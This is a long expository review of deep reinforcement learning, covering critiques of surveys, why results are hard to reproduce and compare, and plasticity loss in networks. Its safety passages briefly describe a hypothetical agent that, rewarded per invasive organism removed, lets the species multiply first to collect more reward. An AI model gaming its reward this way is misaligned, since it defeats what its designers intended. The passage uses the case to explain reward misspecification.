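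Li reports that Google cut energy consumption in its data centres by 40% by using machine learning to manage power. The DeepMind announcement that Li links to gives that figure for the cooling bill, which is only part of what a data centre spends on energy. Li calls the method only "machine learning", though readers may assume it was deep reinforcement learning because that is the survey's subject.

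*State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, by Yitao Liang and colleagues, reports an inconvenient result that Li's survey doesn't discuss. Li gives the paper one line, noting only that a conference accepted it and nominated it for an award. Liang and colleagues built fixed features that imitated some properties of DQN's convolutional network, such as responding to an object in the same way wherever it appears on the screen, and learned only a weighted sum of them. The resulting agent was competitive with DQN. This suggests that part of DQN's success on Atari came from a suitable description of the screen, which people could also design by hand.

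The surveys are more careful about practical use. Li observes that reinforcement learning had many promising applications but few products, and often notes when a result comes from simulation, as with a policy-gradient scheduler that assigned jobs to machines in a computing cluster. François-Lavet and colleagues name systems already in use at Facebook, which decided when to send notifications and which parts of a video to load in advance. But for healthcare, education and traffic control, they mostly describe what the methods might do.

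### A survey of the surveys

Egger, Pepe and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning*, compared 61 reviews from across the sciences. They searched six databases, including PubMed and Google Scholar, for "deep learning" together with "review" or "survey". Only three of the reviews are about reinforcement learning: one by Li, one by Arulkumaran and colleagues, and an earlier one by Mousavi, Schukat and Howley (2016). The book by François-Lavet and colleagues is missing, perhaps because its title contains neither "review" nor "survey".

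| Review | References | Citations by August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Mousavi, Schukat and Howley (2016) | 45 | 57 |
| Li (2017) | 604 | 463 |
| Arulkumaran and colleagues (2017) | 100 | 438 |

Other researchers cited the brief survey almost as often as the one with six times as many references. Together the three surveys received about 5.5% of the 17,306 citations that Egger and colleagues counted for all 61 reviews. Citation counts show how much attention a survey received, which has little to do with whether it is accurate.

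For each review, Egger and colleagues list the methods, advantages, disadvantages and challenges. Condensing reviews this way can introduce errors. The disadvantages listed for Arulkumaran and colleagues' review include that ALVINN, an early self-driving car, cannot adapt to new situations and may not recover from a mistake. But Arulkumaran and colleagues use ALVINN, whose network learned by imitating a human driver, as an example of imitation learning, and then explain why such a system might also need reinforcement learning. The meta-survey therefore presents a weakness of imitation learning as a weakness of deep reinforcement learning.

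In the closing discussion, Li names safety and robustness among the issues that researchers must consider, but Egger and colleagues list neither among the survey's challenges. Their entries for all three reinforcement learning reviews also omit reproducibility, though they record it as a concern in reviews of medical imaging and health records. They repeat Li's remark about the lack of products, though it was more than two years old by the time of their search.

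### How the list of problems changed

The need to choose features by hand disappeared almost immediately after DQN. Li describes choosing them as slow work that usually left something out. According to the summary by Egger and colleagues, the 2016 review by Mousavi and colleagues still listed learning control from raw images as a future challenge. From 2017 on, surveys presented it as the field's main achievement.

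Deep networks partly replaced the work of designing features with the work of collecting experience. Arulkumaran and colleagues note that training directly on images in the real world is rarely feasible because it takes too many samples. Networks that predict the environment also usually need more data than simpler models, because they have many weights to adjust. For this reason, one group working on robots combined a deep Q-learning method with simple linear models of the robot's motion.

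In 2017, Arulkumaran and colleagues treated reproducibility as a matter of shared tools, and pointed to OpenAI Gym, a library of standard test tasks, as a help. A year later, François-Lavet and colleagues treated it as a statistical problem too. They warned that changing only the random seed can change a result considerably, and that a new method may look better only because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the method they compared it with. Peter Henderson, one of the book's five co-authors, had led a 2017 study of these problems, and the chapter containing the warnings cites it repeatedly. The new emphasis may therefore reflect who wrote the book as much as a change in the field.

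Generalisation also became more prominent. François-Lavet and colleagues credit deep learning with important generalisation capabilities and also call generalisation one of the central questions for the future. Both can be true because the word covers two different things. A network can apply what it learned on one screen to a similar one and still fail when the task itself changes. Arulkumaran and colleagues cite a test in Breakout in which researchers put a small wall in front of the bricks. A program that reasoned about causes and effects without a deep network adapted at once, and a deep agent couldn't match it even after practising on the new version.

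Early surveys mention interpretability only in passing. Li treats the lack of it as a common criticism of deep learning that should not stop anyone from using deep learning. Arulkumaran and colleagues hope that combining deep networks with older forms of artificial intelligence will improve interpretability. Researchers have since written separate surveys on explaining and verifying deep reinforcement learning agents.

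The general surveys discuss safety mainly at the end. In their concluding chapter, François-Lavet and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for each organism of an invasive species it removes. To collect the most reward, the agent would probably let the species multiply first and then remove the organisms. They also briefly discuss autonomous weapons, unemployment and inequality. Sutton and Barto also close their textbook with the problem of making agents safe enough to operate in the physical world.

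In 2017, Arulkumaran and colleagues wrote that the theory of neural networks lagged far behind practice, particularly in reinforcement learning. Rawat made much the same observation in 2026.

### When language models arrive

The early surveys treat language as one application among many. Li's survey has sections on dialogue systems, machine translation and text generation. Its closing list includes one line on the paper that introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and describes the paper's method as a way to make a network focus on the important parts of its input.

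François-Lavet and colleagues also describe learning from human feedback in their section on learning without an explicit reward. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people for feedback on an agent's behaviour and used it to train a separate model to predict the reward. The agent could then learn from this model, so it needed much less human feedback. In 2018 the approach looked like a solution for games and simulated robots whose goals were hard to write down, but developers later used it to train language models.

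Successive versions of Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* show how quickly work on language models grew in the field. In the first, from December 2024, Murphy promised only a very brief discussion of them. The 2025 versions give them their own chapter, alongside those on value-based, policy-based, model-based and multi-agent learning. That chapter covers both using reinforcement learning to train language models and using language models to help other agents learn.

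### Which problems belong to the networks?

Surveys seldom distinguish difficulties caused by deep networks from those that belong to reinforcement learning itself, even when their own material would allow it. Arulkumaran and colleagues name three basic challenges. The agent has only the reward to learn from, its own actions determine what it observes, and the consequences of an action may appear much later. They illustrate these with a robot finding its way through a building. The rooms it sees depend on where it goes, and it may reach a dead end because of a turn it took several junctions earlier. The robot would face all three challenges even if it stored its values in a table rather than in a deep network.

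The same is true of the main practical obstacle that François-Lavet and colleagues describe. An agent often can't practise freely in its real environment because of safety, cost or lack of time. It may have to practise in an inaccurate simulator, as robots often do, or learn from a fixed set of records, as in medicine or energy trading. Both restrictions would apply to any learner. Deep networks probably make them more serious because they need so much data, but the survey doesn't separate the networks' effect from that of the restrictions themselves. The example of the invasive species doesn't involve a network either. The agent is rewarded for removing organisms, but the designer wanted fewer of them, and any agent good enough at maximising the reward could discover the difference.

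Sutton and Barto say in their textbook that deep networks still have trouble learning quickly from a single stream of experience, one step at a time. The networks work well when researchers train them on large batches of data, let them play against themselves for a long time, or combine the experience of many agents. The textbook treats these arrangements as ways around a limitation that linear methods and tables have to a much smaller degree.

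Prioritised replay shows how an unsorted list of problems and remedies can mislead. Li includes it among the approaches to the deadly triad, but François-Lavet and colleagues point out that it can distort the estimates, because it replays surprising transitions more often than they happen. Suppose an action returns 100 in 1% of cases and nothing otherwise, so its true value is 1. If the program replays each success ten times as often as each ordinary transition, successes make up about 9% of the training data, and the estimate rises to about 9. The same error would occur if the values were stored in a table instead of a network. Giving the over-represented transitions less weight can correct it.

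In the Atari experiments of van Hasselt and colleagues, strong prioritisation also made soft divergence more common. People use prioritisation because it can speed up learning, but these results suggest that it worsens the instability associated with the triad. Li's list predates those experiments, and a reader who relied on it would have no reason to suspect a problem.

### What developers ask about

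Survey authors are mostly researchers, and they write about research problems. In *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development*, Morovati, Tambon and colleagues (2023) studied the problems of people who build applications. They collected 3,083 posts from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other questions, and kept the 927 whose askers had accepted an answer. Four raters with experience in the field read the posts, two raters for each, and discarded 57 as irrelevant or too general. From the remaining 870 they derived a list of 21 challenges.

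Developers most often had difficulty with comprehension, using programming interfaces, and design. Questions about parallel processing and the software libraries for deep reinforcement learning took the longest to get an accepted answer, which the team used as a measure of difficulty. In one post, a developer's function for choosing the agent's actions converted the network's output into ordinary numbers. This discarded the record of calculations that the program needed to work out how to adjust the weights.

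Morovati and colleagues also surveyed 65 developers, whom they found through GitHub projects. For 18 of the 21 challenges, at least 45% of respondents had run into the problem. This suggests that the list doesn't just reflect who posts on Stack Overflow. But the team had collected 2,531 email addresses, so if they wrote to all of them, fewer than 3% responded. Developers who had struggled may have been more willing to answer.

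A more serious limitation is that the ranking leaves out posts with no accepted answer, because the team couldn't tell whether their answers were correct. These made up about 70% of the posts, compared with 61% for machine learning questions in general according to an earlier study. Some people who posted had forgotten to mark an answer as accepted. Others may have asked the hardest questions, in which case the study underestimates the problems that nobody could solve. Stack Overflow also attracts questions about code, and a developer whose agent fails in a new environment may not have a specific enough question to post there.

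The results are therefore consistent with the surveys, which concentrate on exploration, data efficiency and generalisation, but they add a source of failure that the surveys mostly overlook. A programming mistake can stop the policy from learning without causing an error message, so the developer could easily conclude that the algorithm doesn't work.

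## Why are results hard to reproduce and compare?

Two people can run the same deep reinforcement learning program on the same task and get very different agents. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times to swing a simulated pendulum upright. They changed only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, and about 30% of the runs failed. At that rate, a researcher who tried three seeds would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures.

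### How small differences grow

An agent's policy determines the data it learns from, so a small early difference between two runs can grow, even without a neural network. Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. Action A gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, for an average of 1, and action B always gives 0.9. The agent tries each once, then always takes the one with the higher average so far. In half of all runs, A gives 0 on the first try and the agent never returns to it. Occasional random actions would correct the mistake here, but they may not be enough to correct one that spans hundreds of steps.

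Deep networks add more randomness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the initial weights, the order in which the program replays old transitions and the small batches it trains on, in addition to the agent's exploration and any chance events in the environment. The graphics processor can also add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so two runs with the same seed can drift apart.

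Random initial weights alone probably don't explain the variation, since networks trained by supervised learning start with them too. Tanaka and Mahmood also trained image classifiers 100 times each and measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as a share of the possible range. This gap was at most 5% for the classifiers and often much larger for deep agents. The classifiers had easy, standard tasks, which may exaggerate the contrast, but the result fits the idea that the loop between policy and data amplifies differences that would otherwise stay small.

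### Seeds, networks and codebases

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, tested how much such details affect published results. They worked mainly with simulated robots, including the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper.

The best-known experiment in "Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters" trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups looked like those of two different algorithms. A t-test averaged over the whole of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, which researchers would normally take as strong evidence of a real difference, but both groups had used the same program. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a single split shows that such a false result is possible,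 but not how often it happens.

Changing the network had an even larger effect. PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, and 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. Henderson and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so the larger network used a step size and a clipping range chosen for a smaller one. They found that each update moved the larger network's policy about 33 times as far, measured by KL divergence. The score of 61 is therefore poor evidence against large networks, which might have done well with smaller steps. With the original TRPO code, the larger network scored slightly higher than the small one (2,980 against 2,674), perhaps because TRPO limits the KL divergence directly.

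The team also compared three implementations of TRPO, with the same network and settings:

| TRPO code | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,939 | 2,674 |
| rllab | 834 | 1,303 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 2,828 |

Each score is an average of five runs. The OpenAI code scored lowest of the three on HalfCheetah and highest on Hopper, so it wasn't simply a bad implementation. Someone who wanted a new method to look good on HalfCheetah could have compared it with the OpenAI code without saying anything false.

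The choice of task can also change which algorithm scores best. On HalfCheetah, DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method, scored about 5,000 and TRPO about 1,250. On Hopper, where the agent falls over easily, TRPO scored 2,965 and DDPG 1,632. In Swimmer, an agent can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, so a rising return doesn't prove that it has learned to swim. Henderson and colleagues therefore recommend showing videos of the behaviour along with the scores.

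They also criticise reporting only the best of many trials. Suppose an algorithm's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best three of ten runs will average about 121, an apparent improvement of 21% with no change to the algorithm. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers who select seeds may do this without realising it.

The number of runs needed depends on the noise and on the size of the improvement. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recommends working it out beforehand with a power analysis, which calculates how likely an experiment is to detect a difference of a given size. For the bell curve above, a standard formula gives about 16 runs per algorithm for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point improvement, and about 63 for a 10-point improvement. The paper also notes that every deep reinforcement learning study Henderson and colleagues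 reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did their own study.

### Where PPO's advantage came from

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found nine changes in the standard PPO program besides the clipped objective, which was supposed to explain why PPO outperformed TRPO. None of the nine is specific to PPO, and the PPO paper barely mentioned them or left them out. For example, the program divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread, rescales the observations, sets the initial weights in a special way, and on some tasks reduces the step size during training.

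They tested four of the nine in all 16 combinations, with five runs of each on two simulated robots. Reward scaling, the initial weights and the shrinking step size all made a considerable difference, and PPO needed them to reach its best scores.

To separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the extra changes, the team then built the two missing versions, PPO without the changes and TRPO with them. They trained at least 80 agents for each estimate. The table shows PPO's lead over TRPO in each comparison, calculated from average scores.

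| Task | PPO with the details, TRPO without | Both without | Both with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | +501 | −56 | +242 |
| Hopper | +470 | +99 | +47 |
| Humanoid | +220 | +88 | −224 |

The left-hand column shows the usual comparison, in which PPO wins on every task. When both algorithms have the details, PPO's lead nearly disappears on Hopper, falls by half on Walker2d and becomes a clear loss on Humanoid. The loss on Humanoid may partly reflect tuning, because the researchers searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but used the standard ones for PPO.

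Clipping turned out to matter less than the theory suggests. At the start of each update, the new policy equals the old one, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does not affect the first step. How far the policy then moves depends largely on the optimiser. In the experiments, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit that clipping is meant to enforce. PPO with the implementation details but no clipping beat PPO with clipping but none of the details on all three tasks. Engstrom and colleagues say the version without clipping often matched standard PPO. That is a fair description of the Humanoid result, but on Walker2d it scored 2,867 against 3,292 for standard PPO.

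Researchers have reason to care which part of PPO is responsible for its performance, though a practitioner who only wants a working agent may not. Many later methods build on the clipped objective, so some of the work on them may have gone into a part that contributes little.

### Five programs with the same name

Most researchers take PPO or DQN from a software library instead of writing it themselves. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) identified 23 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, that treated different implementations of the same algorithm as equivalent. They then tested five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games. Three played at a superhuman level in half of their trials, and the other two did so in fewer than 15%. The three better implementations still differed significantly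 from one another in nine games.

Results can be hard to reproduce for trivial reasons. In a pilot study with DQN, researchers found that two libraries treat the start of a game differently. The agent needs a stack of four frames before it has seen four, so Stable Baselines3 fills the gap with copies, while Dopamine fills it with zeros. More importantly, Stable Baselines3 starts reducing random exploration immediately, while Dopamine waits. Researchers might not report either difference, even if they list their hyperparameters, the settings they choose before training.

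Hundal and colleagues also repeated an earlier study with a different implementation of DDPG, and two of the three outcomes they tested were reversed. These reversals don't mean that most of the 23 papers are wrong, since a large effect would probably remain after a change of library. But many reported improvements are small.

### Averages over a few runs

Benchmarks with many games add another problem, because researchers have to combine the scores into one number. They first normalise each score as in the DQN study, but with human performance at 1 instead of 100. The mean of these scores can depend almost entirely on one or two games in which the agent scores 50 times as high as a human, so many papers instead report the median across games, after averaging the runs for each game.

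In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) tested how reliable results from a few runs are. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows an agent about two hours of play per game. Most published results on it came from three or five runs. They ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see how much reported results could vary by chance.

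The medians varied so much that they could put the algorithms in the wrong order. Reliable medians needed about 50 to 100 runs, well above the 20 or 30 that many researchers thought sufficient. In another test, the team compared an algorithm called SPR with a hypothetical version whose scores were 10% higher, and needed 100 runs to detect the difference using medians.

Medians over few runs are also biased, meaning they are wrong on average as well as noisy. Suppose an agent always scores 0.2 on one game and 0.7 on another, while on a third it scores 0 or 1.2 with equal probability. Its true averages are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, so the true median is 0.6. With one run per game, the median is 0.2 if the third game goes badly and 0.7 if it goes well, an average of 0.45. With two runs per game, the average median is about 0.53. The bias depends on the algorithm, so it doesn't cancel out when two algorithms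 are compared. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, more than a third of its average lead over a competitor.

Some papers had also changed how they scored their agents. The published result for the CURL algorithm was its best score at any time during training, while the results for most other algorithms were their scores at the end. CURL appeared to beat an older method, DER. But when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, DER did far better than CURL's published result, and their 100 runs strongly suggested that DER was the better algorithm.

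As a replacement for the median, they recommend the interquartile mean. It pools the scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Take these eight made-up scores:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The mean is 1.5, but without the single score of 8.0 it would be below 0.6. The averages for the four games are 0.05, 0.4, 1.0 and 4.55, so the median is 0.7. For the interquartile mean, we drop 0.0, 0.1, 1.5 and 8.0 and average the other four scores:

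(0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 1.1) / 4 = 0.6

If the 8.0 were 80, the result would still be 0.6. The median is equally resistant to such outliers, but here it depends on only two of the games and is noisier.

Agarwal and colleagues combine the interquartile mean with a stratified bootstrap, which estimates how much the mean would change with different runs. For each game, a computer draws as many scores as there were runs, with replacement, so it may pick the same score twice. One draw might give 0.1 and 0.1 for game A, 0.2 and 0.6 for B, 1.5 and 1.5 for C, and 1.1 and 1.1 for D, with an interquartile mean of 0.75. The computer repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For our eight scores, the range is 0.35 to 0.95, so another agent that scored 0.8 on the same games would not have clearly beaten this one.

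The bootstrap only resamples existing runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that its intervals were about right with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The interquartile mean also leaves out the worst quarter of the scores by design, so it doesn't show how badly an agent does when it fails. To show this, they recommend a performance profile, a curve that gives the share of runs that exceeded each possible score.

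Applying these tools to other benchmarks made many claimed improvements doubtful. In a randomly chosen game from Procgen, a set of 16 games with varying levels, the algorithm UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR, the method it had supposedly improved on. On a set of simulated robot tasks, most of the algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were claimed to beat.

### Choosing the games and their rules

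Results can be hard to compare even when researchers do more runs. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that researchers often don't specify which problem their agents are solving. For example, many Atari games give the player several lives, and a program can either end the episode when one is lost or continue it. If the episode ends, the learning target contains no future reward, so the agent learns to treat losing one life like losing the entire game. By default, CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end the episode when a life is lost, while Dopamine and Gymnasium continue it. Castro trained DQN both ways and found that the choice could greatly change its scores.

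The same is true of how many frames each action lasts, how many frames the agent sees at once, and whether it can use all 18 joystick actions or only those that do something in the game. Two "DQN on Atari" results may therefore come from running the same algorithm on different Markov decision processes.

Castro also compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of the Atari games. Which of the two was better, and by how much, depended heavily on the subset. He used interquartile means with bootstrap intervals, but these only account for random variation between runs, not for the choice of games. Researchers often test on a subset to save computing time, and they often tune their method on the same games they use for the final comparison, so they can unintentionally choose games that favour their method.

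Castro thinks researchers should stop treating the ranking as the goal. Superhuman play at 1980s video games isn't needed for its own sake, so the benchmark is useful only if researchers learn something from it that applies elsewhere. He wants them to look at each game separately, ask why a method helps in some and not in others, and check whether the effect holds when the settings change. This goes further than the 2021 paper he co-wrote, which mainly proposed better ways to compute an overall score. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in the field, reaches a similar conclusion on statistical grounds. It estimates that reliably finding the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds for each algorithm and task, and instead proposes experiments that test specific hypotheses about an algorithm's behaviour.

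### Two replies

One objection to rigorous comparisons is that they take too much computation. According to Agarwal and colleagues (2021), five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games, at the standard length, take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. A hundred runs would take more than 20,000 days, or about 55 years. If reviewers demanded that much, only a few large companies could publish on Atari. This is a good reason not to require 100 runs, but it is weak support for drawing firm conclusions from three. Reporting a wide interval takes almost no extra work, although they acknowledge that researchers have little incentive to make their own claims sound less certain.

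Faster simulators make it quicker to train with many seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every baseline with 20 seeds on eight tasks. On average, the 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and adding more seeds narrowed it much less. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first runs happened to agree, so stopping at three would have made the results look more certain than they were. On the hardest tasks, the interval still extended about 30% of the mean to either side with 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

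Successful applications show that deep reinforcement learning can be useful, which few of its critics deny, but they don't show that a particular algorithm is 10% better than its predecessor. This limits the other reply, that the field's progress must be real because its methods work outside the benchmarks. Castro himself mentions a growing number of practical applications, and the work he cites includes matching drivers with passengers at Lyft and steering balloons in the stratosphere. But he adds that most, if not all, of these successes needed a team of experts in reinforcement learning. If the experts had to adjust the method extensively for each new problem, they had not been able to use benchmark scores to choose one that would work without changes.

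### Has practice improved?

Papers now report uncertainty more carefully, but many still rely on a handful of runs. Major conferences ask authors to complete a checklist that includes a question about error bars. In its checklist answer, *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, reports interquartile means with stratified bootstrap intervals from five seeds, and calls this the "community accepted way" to get significant results. *RL-IF* (2026) reports standard errors from at least three seeds. *Two is better than one* (2026), a paper on language-model training, where a single run can take days, gives no error bars over seeds. Three papers are too few to establish what is typical, but five seeds was already common when Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2017, and Castro's own experiments in 2025 also used five.

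Results are also still sensitive to settings. In one *CRAX* task, reducing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the scores of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a fourth that had previously outscored them.

Better error bars can also mislead readers. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a confidence interval describes how precisely we know the average. The interval shrinks as researchers add runs, even though individual agents still differ as much as before. If 30% of agents fail, 10,000 runs will give a very narrow interval around the average, but 30% of agents will still fail. Tanaka and Mahmood argue that papers should also report the spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles for each task. The standard deviation is a poor substitute because scores often have long tails or two separate peaks. In their pendulum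 experiment, all the failed runs fell more than one standard deviation from the mean.

A few researchers are trying to reduce the variation itself. Tanaka and Mahmood found that normalising the layers of the network made PPO's results more consistent but made little difference to SAC, an off-policy actor-critic method. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) looked at behaviour as well as returns, since two agents with the same return may act differently and fail in different situations. Their method, QED, trains two critics in each run and makes the policy more random wherever the critics' estimates differ. This keeps separate runs close to the same random policy until there is good evidence for a better one. On 18 simulated control tasks, QED reduced the differences between the policies of separate runs by up to a factor of 100 and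 the variance of their returns by about half, although the agents needed somewhat more experience to learn.

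## Why do networks lose the ability to learn during training?

A deep agent can stop improving long before it masters its task, even if its network is large enough to represent a better policy. If researchers then replace some of the weights with random values and continue training, the agent often starts improving again. Long training can apparently leave a network less able to learn than one with random weights. Researchers call this plasticity loss.

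### Moving data and moving targets

In supervised learning, the data set usually stays the same, but a reinforcement learning agent's data keep changing because it reaches new situations as its policy improves. Its targets change too, because they are partly based on its own value estimates. The same game screen might have a target of 5 while the agent plays badly and 50 once it plays well.

A table can keep learning as its targets move, because an entry changes as easily on its millionth update as on its second. In a network, how easily a value changes depends on what earlier training did to the weights. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), cites a proof that linear function approximators don't lose plasticity. Deep networks therefore introduced this difficulty, though the moving targets in reinforcement learning trigger it.

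Plasticity loss also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) lists reports of it in feedforward, convolutional and residual networks and in transformers. Many experiments imitate moving targets by periodically shuffling a data set's labels, which may exaggerate the problem. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that plasticity loss matters less when tasks change gradually. Training an agent like DQN involves both gradual and abrupt change, because the policy shifts bit by bit but each copy to the target network changes all the targets at once.

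### How to tell that a network has lost plasticity

Klein and colleagues define plasticity loss by comparing two networks of the same design, trained on a new task with the same data and amount of training. One starts from its current weights and the other from random weights. If the first ends with an error of 0.30 and the second with 0.10, the plasticity loss is the difference, 0.20.

Plasticity loss differs from forgetting, in which learning a new task ruins a network's performance on an old one. A network can forget while learning the new task perfectly well. Overfitting to early data is one proposed *cause* of plasticity loss. Plasticity loss can mean either that a network becomes unable to fit new data at all or that it fits them but does badly on examples it hasn't seen.

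In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) measured plasticity directly during training. They added a random amount between −1 and 1 to each of the network's predictions and checked how much of the resulting error the network could remove in a fixed number of training steps. The squared error starts at about 0.5 whatever the network had predicted. If training reduces it to 0.1, the network has removed 80% of the error, so its plasticity is 0.8. In their simulated control tasks, plasticity fell most during early training.

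Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the most prominent demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature*. They turned ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, into a sequence of tasks that each required the network to tell two classes apart. The later tasks are no harder than the earlier ones, so a network that kept its plasticity should learn them equally well. Instead, standard networks got gradually worse until they learned no better than a shallow network, so they had lost the benefit of having many layers.

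Dohare and colleagues found the same decline in reinforcement learning problems, and it persisted across many variations of the network and the learning algorithm. Their benchmarks included simulated robots whose conditions changed during training. But Klein and colleagues note that agents can lose plasticity even in an environment that never changes, because their policy and value estimates change as they learn.

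### Overfitting to early experience

In 2022 Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues proposed that agents overfit to their first experiences and can't make good use of better data later. They named this the primacy bias, after people's tendency to give too much weight to what they learn first. It is worst at a high replay ratio, the number of training updates per step in the environment. DQN's ratio is 0.25, or one update for every four actions. Raising the ratio should help an agent learn more from each experience, but beyond a certain point performance often collapses.

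Later work has cast doubt on overfitting as the explanation. According to Bordne and Biedenkapp, Hussing and colleagues (2024) attributed the problem to early divergence of the value estimates. An agent has tried few actions at that stage, and bootstrapping selects untried actions whose values the network happens to overestimate. These overestimates produce large errors, which cause large updates and bigger weights, and bigger weights make the overestimates worse. When Hussing and colleagues rescaled the features (the outputs of the last hidden layer) to a fixed length, agents that had trained heavily on a few early samples could match agents that had not. This shouldn't have been possible if those samples had permanently damaged the network's ability to learn.

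### Features that collapse

A value network ends with a weighted sum of its features. In 2021 Aviral Kumar and colleagues linked poor learning to a fall in the effective rank of these features, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. To compute it, researchers put the features of many states into a matrix and find its singular values, which measure how strongly the features vary in each direction. With the singular values in decreasing order, the effective rank is the smallest *k* for which

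(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

Here *d* is the number of features and δ is a small tolerance. With δ = 0.1, singular values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give an effective rank of 3, because the first three make up 90% of the total. If training changes them to 28, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the effective rank is 1. The network then describes every state almost entirely by one number, which makes it hard to learn separate values for states that differ in other ways.

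Kumar and colleagues attributed the fall in rank mainly to bootstrapping, which lets the largest singular values outgrow the rest. But a larger 2022 study by Çağlar Gülçehre and colleagues found that the link between rank and performance also depended on the step size and the type of unit. Among their agents, which learned from fixed data sets, only a collapse to a very low rank was a reliable sign of poor performance.

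### Dormant neurons

Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If a unit's sum is negative for every state the agent meets, its output and gradient are always 0, so training no longer changes the weights leading into it.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined a score that also catches units that are almost inactive. For each neuron, it divides the average size of the output by the average for the whole layer:

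sᵢ = E|hᵢ| / [(1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ|]

Here hᵢ is the neuron's output, H is the number of neurons in the layer, and E is the average over a sample of states. Suppose four neurons have average outputs of 4, 3, 0.96 and 0.04. Dividing each by the layer's average of 2 gives scores of 2, 1.5, 0.48 and 0.02. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.1, the fourth neuron is dormant. A threshold of 0 counts only completely inactive neurons, so none of these four would be dormant.

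The share of dormant neurons rose steadily while DQN learned to play Atari games. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues trained networks to classify small photographs. The number of dormant neurons fell when the labels were fixed but rose when the labels changed at intervals, jumping at each change. When they then trained agents on a fixed set of recorded games, neurons still went dormant with the usual moving targets but not with fixed random ones. This suggests that the moving targets matter more than the changing data, though other researchers disagree. Elsayed and Mahmood, for example, argue that a network can adjust to new labels by changing only its output layer, while new inputs may require it to relearn its features.

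In another test, Sokar and colleagues took a DQN network with many dormant neurons and trained it to imitate a better agent. The network's performance got worse as training went on, while a randomly initialized network trained the same way kept improving. The DQN network had lost plasticity, but it differed from the random one in all its weights, so the comparison doesn't prove that the dormant neurons were responsible. Removing neurons once they went dormant didn't affect the agent's score.

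### Growing weights and smaller effective steps

Weights often grow during training, partly because an improving agent earns higher returns, which raises its value targets. With a squared-error loss, the size of an update is proportional to the error, so a large target that the network predicts badly causes a large update. Clare Lyle and colleagues found that regression on targets with a large average can damage plasticity even if the targets never change.

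Large weights can slow learning in a network with layer normalisation. Normalisation cancels out the scale of the weights, so only their direction matters. As the weights grow, a step of the same size changes their direction less, which lowers the effective learning rate. For example, a sideways step of 0.1 turns a weight vector of length 1 by 5.7 degrees, but turns one of length 10 by only 0.57 degrees.

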